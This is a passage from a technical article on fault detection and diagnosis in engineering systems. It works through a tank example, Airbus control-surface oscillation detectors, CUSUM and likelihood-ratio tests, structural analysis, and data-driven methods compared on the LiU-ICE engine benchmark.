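x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + 0.5 u(k) − leak − d(k)

One solution is unknown-input decoupling, which means constructing a residual that d cannot affect. With a second level sensor, the difference between the two readings is such a residual. It does not depend on the real level, so it doesn't depend on the draw, and a bias of 5 in one sensor keeps it at 5 permanently. But it doesn't respond to the leak either, because the leak enters the equation in the same place as the draw, and any residual unaffected by one is unaffected by the other. Better mathematics cannot separate the two without another measurement. If a flow meter on the customer's pipe measures the draw, the program can subtract it, and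 the effect of the leak remains in the residual.

In larger systems, the effects of a fault and a disturbance often overlap only partially. Each fault or disturbance shifts the residuals in its own direction, and removing a disturbance's direction also removes the part of the fault that lies along it. If the two directions are at right angles, the whole fault signal remains. At 30 degrees half of it remains, and at 6 degrees a tenth.

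When complete decoupling is impossible or would remove too much of the fault signal, the engineer looks for a compromise. Suppose the draw alternates every second between 1 cm above and 1 cm below its average. With gain 0.4, the tank observer's residual swings by 0.67 either way, while a steady leak of 1 produces −2, three times as much. With gain 0.9, the draw and the leak both produce a residual of magnitude 1. The lower gain works better here because the draw changes faster than the leak. If the draw also changed slowly, no choice of gain would help.

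Optimisation methods do this systematically. A common criterion compares the smallest effect a fault of a given size can have on the residual with the largest effect a disturbance can have. Chow and Willsky applied similar reasoning to model errors, choosing the parity relation that performs best in the worst case. If the tank's factor of 0.9 could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92, the one-step residual can be wrong by up to 0.2 cm when the level is 10 cm from its desired value, which looks like a leak of 0.2.

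Ding and colleagues object that such criteria describe the effects of faults and disturbances but don't measure how far faulty operation is from healthy operation, so the alarm threshold has to be calculated separately. They instead represent a healthy system as the subspace of all combinations of commands and readings it could produce, and use the distance between the actual record and that subspace as the indicator. They report better detection with a similar amount of computing.

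### Oscillating control surfaces on Airbus aircraft

Airliners are a well-documented industrial application of fault detection. A flight-control computer moves each control surface, such as an elevator or aileron, through an actuator. A broken electronic component can feed a false oscillating signal into this control loop, making the surface swing back and forth and putting extra load on the airframe. If the computer cannot detect an oscillation of a given size in time, the designers have to make the structure strong enough to withstand it, which adds weight. The computer must therefore detect the fault within a set number of oscillations.

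On the A380, the computer compares the measured position of the control surface with the position predicted by an actuator model that receives the same command. It filters the residual into frequency bands and counts how often it alternately crosses a positive and a negative threshold. Airbus uses this method on six ailerons, four elevators and two rudders, and tested it for several hundred flight hours. To save computing time, the model treats hydraulic pressure and damping as constant and ignores the force of the air on the surface, which makes the residual less accurate. On one fault-free flight, the residual of an elevator often exceeded 0.3 degrees during rapid manoeuvres, so a threshold that low would have caused many false alarms. A false alarm makes the computer switch to the surface's second actuator, which leaves no spare.

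Airbus engineers and university researchers then estimated the damping and the aerodynamic force during flight. On recorded data, this cut the model's average error from 0.032 to 0.013 degrees, and a threshold of 0.25 degrees no longer caused false alarms. But the estimator also absorbed part of the oscillation it was meant to help detect, much as the tank's observer absorbs a sensor bias. At that threshold, the method could not detect oscillations smaller than 0.4 degrees.

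A certified detector based on nonlinear filtering now flies on the A350, according to *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023). Their own design, a sliding mode observer, won a competition that used a simulation by Airbus and Stellenbosch University. The observer adds a correction whose size does not shrink as the error shrinks. The program uses known limits on the sensor noise and the model's errors to calculate upper and lower bounds on the estimation error for a healthy actuator. A fault can make the lower bound exceed the upper one, which cannot happen with a healthy actuator, so the program then raises an alarm.

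Keijzer and colleagues prove that the detector never gives a false alarm while the assumed limits hold, and that it detects any fault that is large enough and lasts long enough. It gave no false alarms in 96,000 simulations. For oscillations slower than 3 cycles per second, the detector needed about the same amplitude as the A380 method to detect them in time. For faster oscillations, the A380 method needed two to three times the amplitude that the detector did. Each update takes only 120 simple operations, which matters on a flight-control computer.

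The simulations are weak evidence that the detector avoids false alarms, because they drew the uncertain parameters from the same ranges that the detector assumes. Real flights do test those ranges, and the detector also gave no false alarm in 109 minutes of Airbus flight data. But a detector that averaged one false alarm an hour would still have about a one in six chance of giving none in that time. The case for the detector therefore depends mainly on the proof and on whether the assumed limits are right. The detector also cannot determine whether the false signal comes from the position sensor or from the command to the actuator.

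Few designs get as far as the one on the A350. In ADDSAFE, a European project on fault diagnosis for aircraft, five of the 14 designs reached a demonstration on Airbus's test benches in Toulouse, the last stage before flight tests, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*.

### Neural networks inside an observer

All these methods depend on a good model, and a fault can change a process in ways that nobody has modelled. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the observer and adds two neural networks, one to estimate actuator faults and the other sensor faults. The networks are trained beforehand on fault data. Because no training set contains every fault, the last layer of each network continues to adapt during operation, using the difference between measured and predicted outputs.

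The adaptation rule, mirror descent, differs from ordinary gradient descent in how it measures the distance between two sets of weights. The designer can choose this measure to slow learning for faults that are hard to tell apart and to favour explanations that involve only a few faults at once.

The first of the paper's two main results is that an actuator or sensor fault can be isolated at a given moment exactly when its effect on the outputs and their rates of change is not a combination of the other faults' effects. Geometrically, the angle between the fault's direction and the space spanned by the others must be greater than zero. On the tank, a leak and a sensor bias meet this condition because a bias shifts the reading, while a leak changes how fast the reading moves. But the condition compares faults only with one another and does not account for uncertainty about the state. An engineer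 who doesn't know the real level still cannot distinguish a slow sensor drift from a growing leak.

The second result is that the errors in the estimated state and in the adapted weights remain bounded, though not necessarily small, and that the state error shrinks exponentially to within a fixed range. The proof assumes bounded disturbances, an observer that converges when there are no faults, and networks that could represent the faults to within a bounded error if their last layers had the right weights. The last assumption is hard to check for a fault that nobody has seen. The proof also gives no limit on false alarms or on the time to detection.

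The demonstration simulates a spacecraft that controls its attitude with four reaction wheels, which turn the craft by speeding up or slowing down. One wheel dropped to 25 per cent of its normal effect for 30 seconds and another to 50 per cent for 25 seconds, and the two faults partly overlapped in time. Mirror descent and gradient descent estimated the attitude about equally well, but mirror descent estimated the wheel faults more accurately. When Taheri and colleagues added false oscillations of up to 2 degrees to the roll and pitch sensors, mirror descent's fault estimate for the healthy yaw sensor stayed near zero, while gradient descent's drifted away. Only the fault detector used learning; the controller was conventional, so the simulation did not test the supervision of a learned controller.

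## Deciding that a fault is present and finding which one

A healthy plant's residual is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are inexact. A supervision program must therefore decide whether a residual has moved far enough from zero to indicate a fault. If it has, the program must work out which part of the plant is responsible, since different faults can produce the same residual.

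### Setting the threshold

Suppose the tank observer's residual is white Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm when there is no fault. Gaussian means the values follow the bell curve, and white means each value is independent of the ones before it. An alarm limit of 1.5 cm in either direction is three standard deviations from zero. The probability that a fault-free reading exceeds this limit is only 0.0027, but with 86,400 readings a day, that produces about 233 false alarms daily. A limit of 2.5 cm reduces them to about one every 20 days.

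The wider limit also slows detection. A leak of 0.5 cm a second shifts the average residual to −1 cm, so the noise has to push a reading down another 1.5 cm before the alarm sounds. This takes about 740 readings on average, or 12 minutes. By then the leak has drained liquid equal to 370 cm of level. With the limit at 1.5 cm, the alarm would sound after about 6 seconds.

*Detection of Abrupt Changes* (Basseville and Nikiforov, 1993) treats monitoring as the statistical problem of detecting a change in the parameters of a random process. One of the simplest methods it describes is a counter, which raises an alarm only when several readings have passed the limit. On the tank, requiring three readings in a row beyond 1.24 cm on the same side also gives one false alarm in 20 days, and it cuts the average delay to 45 seconds.

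### Adding up small deviations

Once the leak has started, nearly every residual is a little too low, but a fixed limit judges each one separately. The cumulative-sum algorithm (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the evidence up. To detect a shift to −1 cm, it works as follows:

1. Start with a sum g of zero.
2. After each reading, reverse the sign of the residual, subtract 0.5 and add the result to g.
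3. If g is now negative, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when g reaches the threshold, here 3.36 cm.

The sum is g(k) = max[0, g(k−1) − r(k) − 0.5], where 0.5 is half the expected shift. In a healthy tank g falls by 0.5 a second on average and keeps returning to zero, while with the leak it rises by 0.5 a second. A second sum, with +r(k) in place of −r(k), detects upward shifts. The table shows the first sum for three healthy readings and seven with a leak.

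| Tank | Residual | g |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.3 | 0 |
| Healthy | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Healthy | 0.1 | 0 |
| Leaking | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| Leaking | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Leaking | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| Leaking | −0.9 | 2.2 |
| Leaking | −0.4 | 2.1 |
| Leaking | −1.3 | 2.9 |
| Leaking | −1.1 | 3.5, alarm |

The alarm sounds at the seventh reading, although no single residual exceeded even the narrower limit of 1.5. The last time g was zero is also an estimate of when the fault began.

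The threshold of 3.36 and the delay in the last row below both come from Basseville and Nikiforov's approximation for the average time to an alarm.

| Test | False alarms | Average delay for a leak of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One residual beyond 1.5 | 233 a day | 6 s |
| One residual beyond 2.5 | One in 20 days | 740 s |
| Three in a row beyond 1.24 | One in 20 days | 45 s |
| CUSUM | One in 20 days | 7 s |

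These delays are measured from when the residual has settled at −1. The observer takes a few seconds to respond, so CUSUM raises its alarm about 9 seconds after the leak begins.

The 0.5 that CUSUM subtracts comes from the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a residual's probability density under a leak to its density in a healthy tank. For the tank, this equals −4r − 2, four times the amount that CUSUM adds. A sum of 3.36 therefore means that the readings since the suspected start are nearly 700,000 times more probable with a leak than without one.

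No other test can do much better than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on the statistician Gary Lorden, explains that he compared detectors with the same average time between false alarms by their expected delay in the worst case. In 1971 he proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become very rare. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give that delay as the logarithm of the average number of readings between false alarms, divided by the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading after the change. For the tank this is ln(1,740,000) / 2, or 7.2 readings.

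CUSUM's delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. If the tank springs a leak once in ten years, one false alarm every 20 days means about 180 false alarms for every real one, and the operator will soon stop believing them. Reducing the rate to one false alarm in ten years lengthens CUSUM's delay from 7 readings to 10. With a single fixed limit, the delay would grow from 12 minutes to about six hours.

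CUSUM assumes the engineer knows the size of the shift in advance. If the leak is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the residual settles at −0.4, and the sum's drift in the healthy direction still slightly outweighs the effect of the leak. An alarm then takes about four minutes, compared with 40 seconds for a CUSUM tuned to the smaller leak. The fixed limit of 2.5 would take 21 hours.

Very small shifts are still hard to detect. Xie and colleagues show a simulated signal whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see in a plot. CUSUM raised an alarm 60 readings after the change, but half the threshold would have caused a false alarm long before the change. That run was lucky, because the approximation used for the tank gives an average delay of about 250 readings at the higher threshold, and a false alarm about every 1,000 readings.

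### Faults of unknown size

The generalised likelihood ratio test (GLR) estimates the size of the shift instead of assuming it. For every possible starting time, it finds the shift that best explains the residuals since then, and it computes how much more probable that shift makes them. For a constant shift in the tank's residual, the result is

G(k) = the largest value, over all starting times, of (sum of the residuals since then)² / (0.5 n)

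where n is the number of readings since the starting time and 0.5 is twice the variance of the noise. The seven leak readings in the table add up to −7, so G is 49 / 3.5 = 14. Their average of −1 corresponds to a leak of 0.5 cm a second, so the test also estimates the size of the fault.

The test needs more computation than CUSUM because the program generally cannot update G from its previous value. After one day, it would have to consider 86,400 starting times every second. Engineers therefore usually search only a recent window, which limits how small a fault the test can find. With an alarm threshold of 15, detecting a shift of 0.1 cm takes about 750 readings, so a 60-second window would usually miss it. In 1973, Lorden and Eisenberger proposed an approximation that needs less computation. It runs two CUSUMs side by side, one tuned to large shifts and one to small shifts.

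GLR can also test for a pattern in time, such as the fading residual of a sudden sensor fault. If the level sensor reads 2 cm high, the residual falls from 2 to 0.4 within a few seconds. The CUSUM above would rise to 2.6 and then fall, unless noise carried it over the threshold. A GLR that compares the residuals with the known fading pattern passes 15 after ten readings, noise aside. This assumes that the fault arrives suddenly, since a slow drift would leave a different pattern.

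### Correlated noise

All of these figures assume that the residuals are independent, but real disturbances often last longer than one reading. If small unmeasured draws from the tank give neighbouring residuals a correlation of 0.5, the same share of readings still falls beyond the fixed limit, but in bunches. CUSUM is affected far more, because it treats several low readings in a row as separate evidence when one random dip may have caused them all. By a rough calculation, the threshold of 3.36 would then give false alarms several times an hour instead of once in 20 days.

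Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for correlated data, which uses the probability of each value given the earlier ones. On the tank, it would test only r(k) − 0.5 r(k−1), the part of the residual that the previous one does not predict. This restores the false-alarm rate, but the detection delay rises from 7 readings to about 20, because correlated readings contain less information.

Correlation can also make false alarms rarer than the formula predicts. If the only noise is in the level sensor, the tank's observer with gain 0.4 gives neighbouring residuals a correlation of −0.24, so their errors partly cancel when CUSUM adds them. The formulas give a good starting threshold, but an engineer still has to check it on a long record of fault-free operation.

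### Adaptive thresholds and set-membership tests

Model errors can cause false alarms. In the earlier observer example, using a valve factor of 0.55 instead of the correct 0.5 shifted a healthy tank's residual to 0.4. With that shift, the fixed limit of 2.5 gives a false alarm about every 21 hours. CUSUM gives one about every four minutes, because it is sensitive to small shifts in the residual whether they come from a leak or a model error.

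An adaptive threshold widens the limit when the model is likely to be less accurate. If the engineer knows that the valve's factor is wrong by at most 0.05, the largest residual this error can cause follows from the observer:

m(k+1) = 0.5 m(k) + 0.05 |u(k)|

The alarm limit becomes 2.5 + m(k). It rises to 2.9 while the valve is 4 points from normal and falls back to 2.5 when the valve returns to normal. A fixed limit that allowed for valve movements of 20 points would have to be 4.5. The method assumes that the engineer knows where the model is wrong and by how much. Basseville and Nikiforov also use the term for the way CUSUM compares the running total of evidence with its own lowest value so far.

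A set-membership test replaces probabilities with firm limits on the noise and the model error. Suppose the tank's sensor noise never exceeds 1.5 cm. A reading of 0 cm then means the real level is between −1.5 and 1.5 cm. With the valve at its normal opening, the model predicts that the next level will be between −1.35 and 1.35 cm. If the next reading is 3 cm, the level must be between 1.5 and 4.5 cm. No level fits both ranges, so there must be a fault. If the ranges overlap, the program keeps the overlap and uses it to make the next prediction.

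A healthy tank can never cause an alarm in this test while the assumed limits hold. The sliding mode observer that Keijzer and colleagues tested on Airbus data relies on similar reasoning. But the test misses every fault whose effects a healthy plant could also produce within those limits. If the engineer also allows for an unmeasured draw of up to 0.5 cm a second, the test never detects a steady leak of 0.5 cm a second. The limits are also hard to choose, because Gaussian noise has no maximum. Sensor noise that gives the residual a standard deviation of 0.5 cm would be enough to push it past 1.5 cm about 80 times a day.

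### Finding which part is at fault

If the response to a change depends on its cause, a supervision system has to identify the cause as well as detect the change. The Space Shuttle's main engines had limits on critical measurements such as pump speed and chamber pressure, and a faulty sensor could shut down a healthy engine. *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* (Pill, Jung and colleagues) attributes launch delays, aborted ground tests and the launch abort of flight STS-51-F to faulty sensors.

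The tank has the same problem. A steady residual of −2 could come from either a leak of 1 cm a second or a level sensor that reads 10 cm low. Once the residual has settled, distinguishing the two faults requires more measurements.

Suppose that the owner adds a second level sensor and a flow meter on the inlet. The program can then compute four residuals:

- A is the reading of level sensor 1 minus that of level sensor 2.
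- B is the measured inflow minus the inflow that the valve command should produce.
- C is the residual of an observer that uses level sensor 1 and the measured inflow.
- D is the residual of the same observer with level sensor 2.

The fault signature table lists how each fault affects them after they have settled. Inflow is in centimetres of level per second.

| Fault | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
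| Level sensor 1 reads 10 low | −10 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Level sensor 2 reads 10 low | 10 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Leak of 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Valve delivers 1 too little | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow meter reads 1 too high | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

Each fault disturbs a different combination of residuals, so the combination identifies the fault even if its size is unknown. The valve fault leaves C and D at zero because both observers use the measured inflow instead of the commanded one. The last row is there because added instruments can also fail.

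Thresholds make the table harder to use. If level sensor 1 reads only 3 cm low, A is −3 but C settles at −0.6, too small to exceed a limit of 2.5. The program then detects a change only in A, which matches no row. A residual that stays near zero is therefore weaker evidence than one that is clearly nonzero.

### What the equations alone can show

A plant with hundreds of equations has far too many possible residuals to choose by hand. In structural analysis, the method that Blanke and colleagues use to find redundant equations, the engineer ignores the numbers and records only which unknowns appear in which equation. For the tank with all its instruments, treating the level at successive seconds as one unknown signal, the record looks like this:

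| Equation | Fault that breaks it | Contains real level | Contains real inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Level balance | Leak | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Valve | Valve fault | No | Yes |
| 3. Level sensor 1 | Fault in that sensor | Yes | No |
| 4. Level sensor 2 | Fault in that sensor | Yes | No |
| 5. Flow meter | Fault in the meter | No | Yes |

A minimal overdetermined set is a group of equations that has one more equation than unknowns and contains no smaller group with more equations than unknowns. Equations 3 and 4 form such a set because both determine the level. The full list is {3, 4}, {2, 5}, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. The first four sets give residuals A to D, and {1, 2, 3} gives the original observer.

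A residual can respond only to faults in the equations used to compute it. One fault is therefore separable from another if some set contains the first fault's equation but not the second's. With only level sensor 1, the only set is {1, 2, 3}, and no two faults are separable. A second level sensor separates the two sensor faults from each other, but every set that contains the leak also contains the valve. With a flow meter instead of the second level sensor, the valve fault becomes separable, but the leak and the sensor fault always appear in the same sets. The owner needs both instruments to separate these faults, and can work this out before measuring any of the tank's parameters.

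For larger systems, software uses the Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition, which sorts the equations into a part with too few equations for its unknowns, a part with just enough and a part with a surplus. Only faults in the surplus part are detectable. To find out whether one fault can be distinguished from another, the software removes the second fault's equation and checks whether the first fault is still in the surplus part.

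The result is a best case. For example, it shows that B should reveal a half-blocked valve, but B stays at zero until the valve moves away from its normal opening, so the program may need to move the valve as a test to detect the fault. Noise and model errors can hide other responses.

In *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, Jung (2019) tested how well faults can be diagnosed when the engineer knows which variables influence each other but not the formulas. He simulated two connected water tanks with four sensors and trained seven groups of neural networks on fault-free data to learn the missing relations. Each group contained only the connections of one redundant set of equations, so its residual should respond only to faults in the part of the system those equations describe.

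When the first tank leaked, two residuals changed clearly. Their equation sets shared two equations, the level balance of the first tank and the sensor for its outflow, which narrowed the search to the actual leak and a possible fault in that sensor. A third residual should also have changed, which would have left only the level balance, but it did not, probably because the network was too inaccurate. A strict comparison with the signature table would have matched no fault.

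In the second test, Jung simulated a clogged outlet pipe on the second tank and again narrowed the fault to two equations. Another residual jumped when the fault began and then returned to normal. An alarm triggered by that brief jump would have singled out the outlet, so whether isolation succeeds can also depend on the choice of detector. Jung judged both simulated faults by how the distributions of the residuals shifted. The two tests show that the idea works, but they don't measure how often it does.

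### Diagnosis from contradictions

Computer scientists developed a related method, consistency-based diagnosis, from formal logic. The program has a description of how each component behaves when it works. It first assumes that all the components work and compares the behavior this predicts with the observations. If the two disagree, at least one of the components used to make the prediction must be faulty, and the set of components used is called a conflict. A diagnosis is a set of faulty components that includes at least one member of every conflict and would miss a conflict if any component were removed. GDE was the first program to implement the method, according to Puig and Simani's *Diagnosis and Fault-tolerant Control 1* (2021).

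If the tank's residuals A and C depart from zero, they give the conflicts {sensor 1, sensor 2} and {sensor 1, tank, flow meter}. Three diagnoses explain both conflicts: a fault in sensor 1, faults in sensor 2 and the tank, or faults in sensor 2 and the flow meter. If each component independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the first diagnosis is about 1,000 times as likely as either of the others.

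The signature table would give only the first diagnosis, because it lists only single faults and treats the zero in D as proof that the tank does not leak. Consistency-based diagnosis does not use a zero as evidence, since a fault may be too small to notice or two faults may cancel. For example, if sensor 2 reads 10 cm high while the tank leaks 1 cm a second, the four residuals settle at −10, 0, −2 and 0, the same values as if sensor 1 read 10 cm low.

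The difference matters more when several faults are likely. If A, C and D all depart from zero, no single fault in the table fits. The conflicts give five possible pairs of faults: both level sensors, or either level sensor together with the tank or the flow meter. An engineer could add a row to the table for every pair, but 100 possible faults make 4,950 pairs, not counting groups of three.

Computing the diagnoses can also take a long time. Raymond Reiter, who laid the foundations of the method, argued for finding the conflicts first because solvers were too slow to search for diagnoses directly. Pill and colleagues point out that solvers have since improved enough to make direct search very competitive.

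Consistency-based diagnosis needs only a description of normal behaviour, so it can locate a fault that nobody has seen before. A signature table derived from the equations can do the same, as Jung's leak showed. Neither method can determine what kind of fault the new one is, but a technician at least knows which part to inspect. One task in the DX Competition, a contest for diagnosis programs, requires a program to decide whether a fault in a rocket engine is a known kind or a new one. Engineers cannot collect examples of every rocket engine fault, because deliberately causing one could destroy the engine.

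Both methods can still point to the wrong part when the model does not include the fault. Suppose that the two level sensors share a power supply, and a fault in it makes both read 10 cm low. A stays at zero while C and D settle at −2, exactly as with a leak of 1, so the signature table indicates a leak. Consistency-based diagnosis does list a fault in both sensors, but if it assumes that components fail independently, it ranks that far below a leak. Meanwhile, under the usual controller, the real level is 8 cm too high. An engineer can fix this by including the power supply in the model as a separate component, but will do so only if the hazard analysis has identified it.

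## Training a fault detector on plant data

Nearly every residual so far has come from equations that an engineer wrote down. Writing them for a large or complicated plant takes a long time and expert knowledge. Jung, Frisk and colleagues (2025) point out in *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* that even when a model exists, engineers may have built it for control design or may not know its parameters. Recorded data can then replace the model or fill in its missing parts.

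Plants usually have plenty of records of healthy operation but few of faults, which are rare and expensive or dangerous to cause on purpose. Pill and colleagues report that companies also often keep their data confidential. One recording of each fault would not be enough, because the data look different when a sensor reads 5 per cent high than when it reads 20 per cent low, and different again in cold weather or at full load.

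### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a plant's measurements normally vary together. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, each with noise of standard deviation 1 cm. Operators change the desired level during the day, so the real level varies with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Healthy readings, plotted one sensor against the other, form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal. Their variance is 51 cm² along the diagonal and 1 cm² across it. PCA keeps the long direction as its model of the tank and treats the short one as noise.

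Two statistics then describe each new pair of readings, y1 and y2, measured from the average level:

T² = (y1 + y2)² / 102

SPE = (y1 − y2)² / 2

T-squared is the squared distance along the diagonal, divided by the usual variance in that direction. The squared prediction error (SPE) is the squared distance from the diagonal. An alarm limit of 9 on each corresponds to three standard deviations. Leaving out noise, three situations give these values:

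| Situation | Readings | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 8 cm above average | 8 and 8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 reads 5 cm low, and the controller has reacted | −1 and 4 | 0.1 | 12.5 |
| Level 16 cm above average | 16 and 16 | 10.0 | 0 |

SPE detects the sensor fault because the two readings no longer agree. A separate limit on each sensor would have to be about 15 cm to give the same false-alarm rate, so it would miss this fault. T-squared raises an alarm at 16 cm because the level is unusual, even though the sensors agree. PCA cannot distinguish a tank that is about to overflow from one that the operators are running at a level they never used while the training data were being collected.

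With more measurements, the program scales each one to a mean of zero and a variance of one, computes the covariance matrix and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues λ. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the components of the current measurements x along these eigenvectors, and x̂ is the point rebuilt from those components alone, then

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

SPE = |x − x̂|²

PCA on simultaneous readings does not capture how the plant changes over time. Adding earlier readings and commands helps, because the directions with little variance then approximate parity relations such as y(k+1) − 0.9 y(k) − 0.5 u(k). But PCA picks up every relation that held in the training data, including the controller's rule u = −0.8 y. Changing the controller can therefore set off an alarm even when the tank is healthy.

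### Autoencoders and classifiers

PCA can represent only straight-line relations. An autoencoder is a neural network that can represent curved ones. Its encoder compresses the measurements into a few numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the measurements from them. Engineers train both parts on healthy data to make the rebuilding error small, and set an alarm limit slightly above or below the largest error in those data. They assume that the network will rebuild faulty data badly because it was trained only on healthy data.

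PCA and autoencoders detect unusual data but don't identify the fault. A supervised classifier does, because it is trained on examples labelled with the fault that was present. It can work well when later faults resemble those examples. But a basic classifier has to choose a fault from its training data even when the actual fault is of a new type. Open-set classifiers can instead output "unknown fault" when the data resemble none of the examples.

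### Networks built on the plant's equations

A hybrid model has a structure based on physics and details learned from data, like the networks Jung trained on two simulated water tanks. For the example tank, the model could be x(k+1) = x(k) + g(x(k), u(k)), where g is a small neural network. An unrestricted network could use any other signal that happened to vary with the level, and would need more data to learn which signals matter.

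In *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, Jung (2020) automated the design for the air path of a car engine. He used structural analysis to find 144 minimal overdetermined sets in a model of 94 equations. In 17 of them, a program could calculate all the changing quantities by adding up their rates of change, as the tank formula does. He built networks from the sets to predict a pressure or the air flow, and trained them only on data from fault-free driving.

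Each residual responded most strongly to a fault in the sensor whose reading its network predicted. CUSUM detected faults that were barely visible in single readings. A leak in the intake manifold, which distributes air to the cylinders, still produced residuals that overlapped with those from a fault in the manifold's pressure sensor. Jung left out the networks for predicting temperatures because the temperatures changed too little during the recordings to train them.

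The four methods need different data:

| Method | Training data | What an alarm reveals |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Healthy operation in all normal conditions | Something is unusual |
| Autoencoder | The same, but usually more of it | Something is unusual |
| Supervised classifier | Labelled examples of each fault, in many sizes and conditions | Which known fault it resembles |
| Hybrid residual networks | Healthy operation, plus knowledge of which variables affect each other | Which part of the plant is suspect |

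### The Tennessee Eastman process

Since the 1990s, researchers have often compared such methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that James Downs and Ernest Vogel of the Eastman company published in 1993. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 inputs that a controller can adjust, and the usual test set contains 21 faults. PCA easily detects large faults, such as the loss of a feed. But PCA and other standard methods rarely detect fault 3 (a step change in the temperature of one feed), fault 9 (random variation in the same temperature) or fault 15 (a sticking cooling-water valve on the condenser).

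These three faults affect the measurements so little that a detector raises hardly more alarms with them than without them. A high detection rate for them therefore means little unless the same detector has a low false-alarm rate on new healthy data. Simulated benchmarks also avoid data scarcity. Jung and colleagues note that contestants can use a simulator to generate more training data, or even to work out the model behind it.

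### The Linköping engine benchmark

Jung and colleagues built the LiU-ICE benchmark from recordings of a turbocharged four-cylinder petrol engine from Volvo Cars. The engine ran on a test bench at Linköping University in Sweden through a standard half-hour driving cycle with city and motorway sections. Eight sensors measured the pressure and temperature at the intercooler (which cools the compressed air), the pressure in the intake manifold, the air flow through the filter, the throttle position, the engine speed, and the pressure and temperature of the surrounding air. Two actuator signals gave the amount of injected fuel and the position of the wastegate, a valve that controls how much exhaust gas drives the turbocharger. A computer stored all ten signals 20 times a second.

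The contestants also received the engine's 94 equations, 14 of them dynamic, but not the parameter values. They had to diagnose four types of fault. Three were faults in the sensors for intercooler pressure, manifold pressure and air flow, with readings between 20 per cent too low and 15 per cent too high. The fourth was a leak in the intake manifold through a hole of 4 or 6 mm. The organisers altered the sensor readings inside the engine's control unit, so the controller reacted to the false values and the effects spread to other signals. Each fault began about two minutes into a recording and lasted until the end.

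For the 2024 competition at the SAFEPROCESS symposium, the training data covered four hours, with one healthy recording and seven faulty ones. In these data, the manifold pressure sensor only read too low, and the air flow sensor only too high. The test data, which stayed secret until after the competition, consisted of 17 recordings totaling about 8.5 hours. They included errors in both directions and errors of sizes that were not in the training data.

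Six teams entered. In the table, identification is the share of correctly detected faulty readings for which the program ranked the true fault first.

| Solution | False alarms | Detection | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw: residuals from 13 learned models, then classifiers | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| Bergamo: continually re-estimated coefficients | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| Central South University: matching short stretches of data to known faults | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
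| Islamic Azad University and partners: neuro-fuzzy models | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| Central South University: deep neural classifier | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| Fraunhofer IEM and Victoria: variational autoencoders with classifiers | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

Detection rates are fairly similar, but false-alarm rates range from almost none to more than two-thirds. The Warsaw, Bergamo and neuro-fuzzy solutions had the fewest false alarms, and all three combine evidence over ten seconds or more. The matching method uses 2.5 seconds of data, and the autoencoder solution evaluates each reading separately. Averaging over a longer period removes brief errors but not a lasting shift.

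Jung and colleagues suspect such a shift because the pressure and temperature of the surrounding air differed between recordings, and both affect how the engine behaves. All six solutions did well on the one test recording without any fault, so most false alarms must have come from the two healthy minutes at the start of each of the other 16. The test contained only about an hour of healthy driving, half of it in the fault-free recording.

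The Bergamo team used a form of parameter estimation. One of its four equations relates the intercooler pressure to the throttle position and its square, and the program updates the coefficients as the engine runs. The four sets of coefficients respond to different faults, so a signature table can identify the fault. Jung and colleagues cite this solution as an example of a promising direction, looking for indicators that respond to faults but not to outside conditions.

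Most solutions had trouble with errors in a direction that was absent from their training data. The Warsaw solution identified manifold pressure faults well when the sensor read too low, as in the training data, but poorly when it read too high. Its results also varied considerably across ten training runs that differed only in the networks' random starting values.

The Warsaw entrant, Anna Sztyber-Betley, had first tried to use the engine's equations to predict which residual should respond to which fault. This failed because several sets of equations used the same sensors but predicted different responses. A network trained only on those sensors' data cannot represent one set rather than another. Jung's networks avoid some of this ambiguity by copying the internal structure of the equations, but the training data still determine what each part of the network learns.

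A team's own tests can be very misleading. The deep classifier's designers had reported identification rates between 80 and 99.6 per cent for the four faults, compared with 37.2 per cent in the competition. They had split samples from the same recordings between the training and test sets. Samples a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so such a test mostly measures how well the network remembers its training data. A fairer test would use whole recordings held back from training, preferably from different days.

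### A new driving cycle

For the 2025 competition, the organisers released recordings of many more fault sizes and then tested the entries on a different driving cycle. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues describe the winning entry in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*. The entry detects faults with an autoencoder built from transformers, a type of neural network for sequences. The autoencoder takes the last five samples, compresses them and rebuilds the current one. If 80 per cent of the results from the last seven seconds are abnormal, a filter raises a fault alarm that stays on for the rest of the recording.

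To identify the fault, the team used structural analysis to choose four sets of equations. For each set, they trained a small network on fault-free data to predict one signal from the others. A classifier trained on recordings of faults then classifies the fault from the four residuals.

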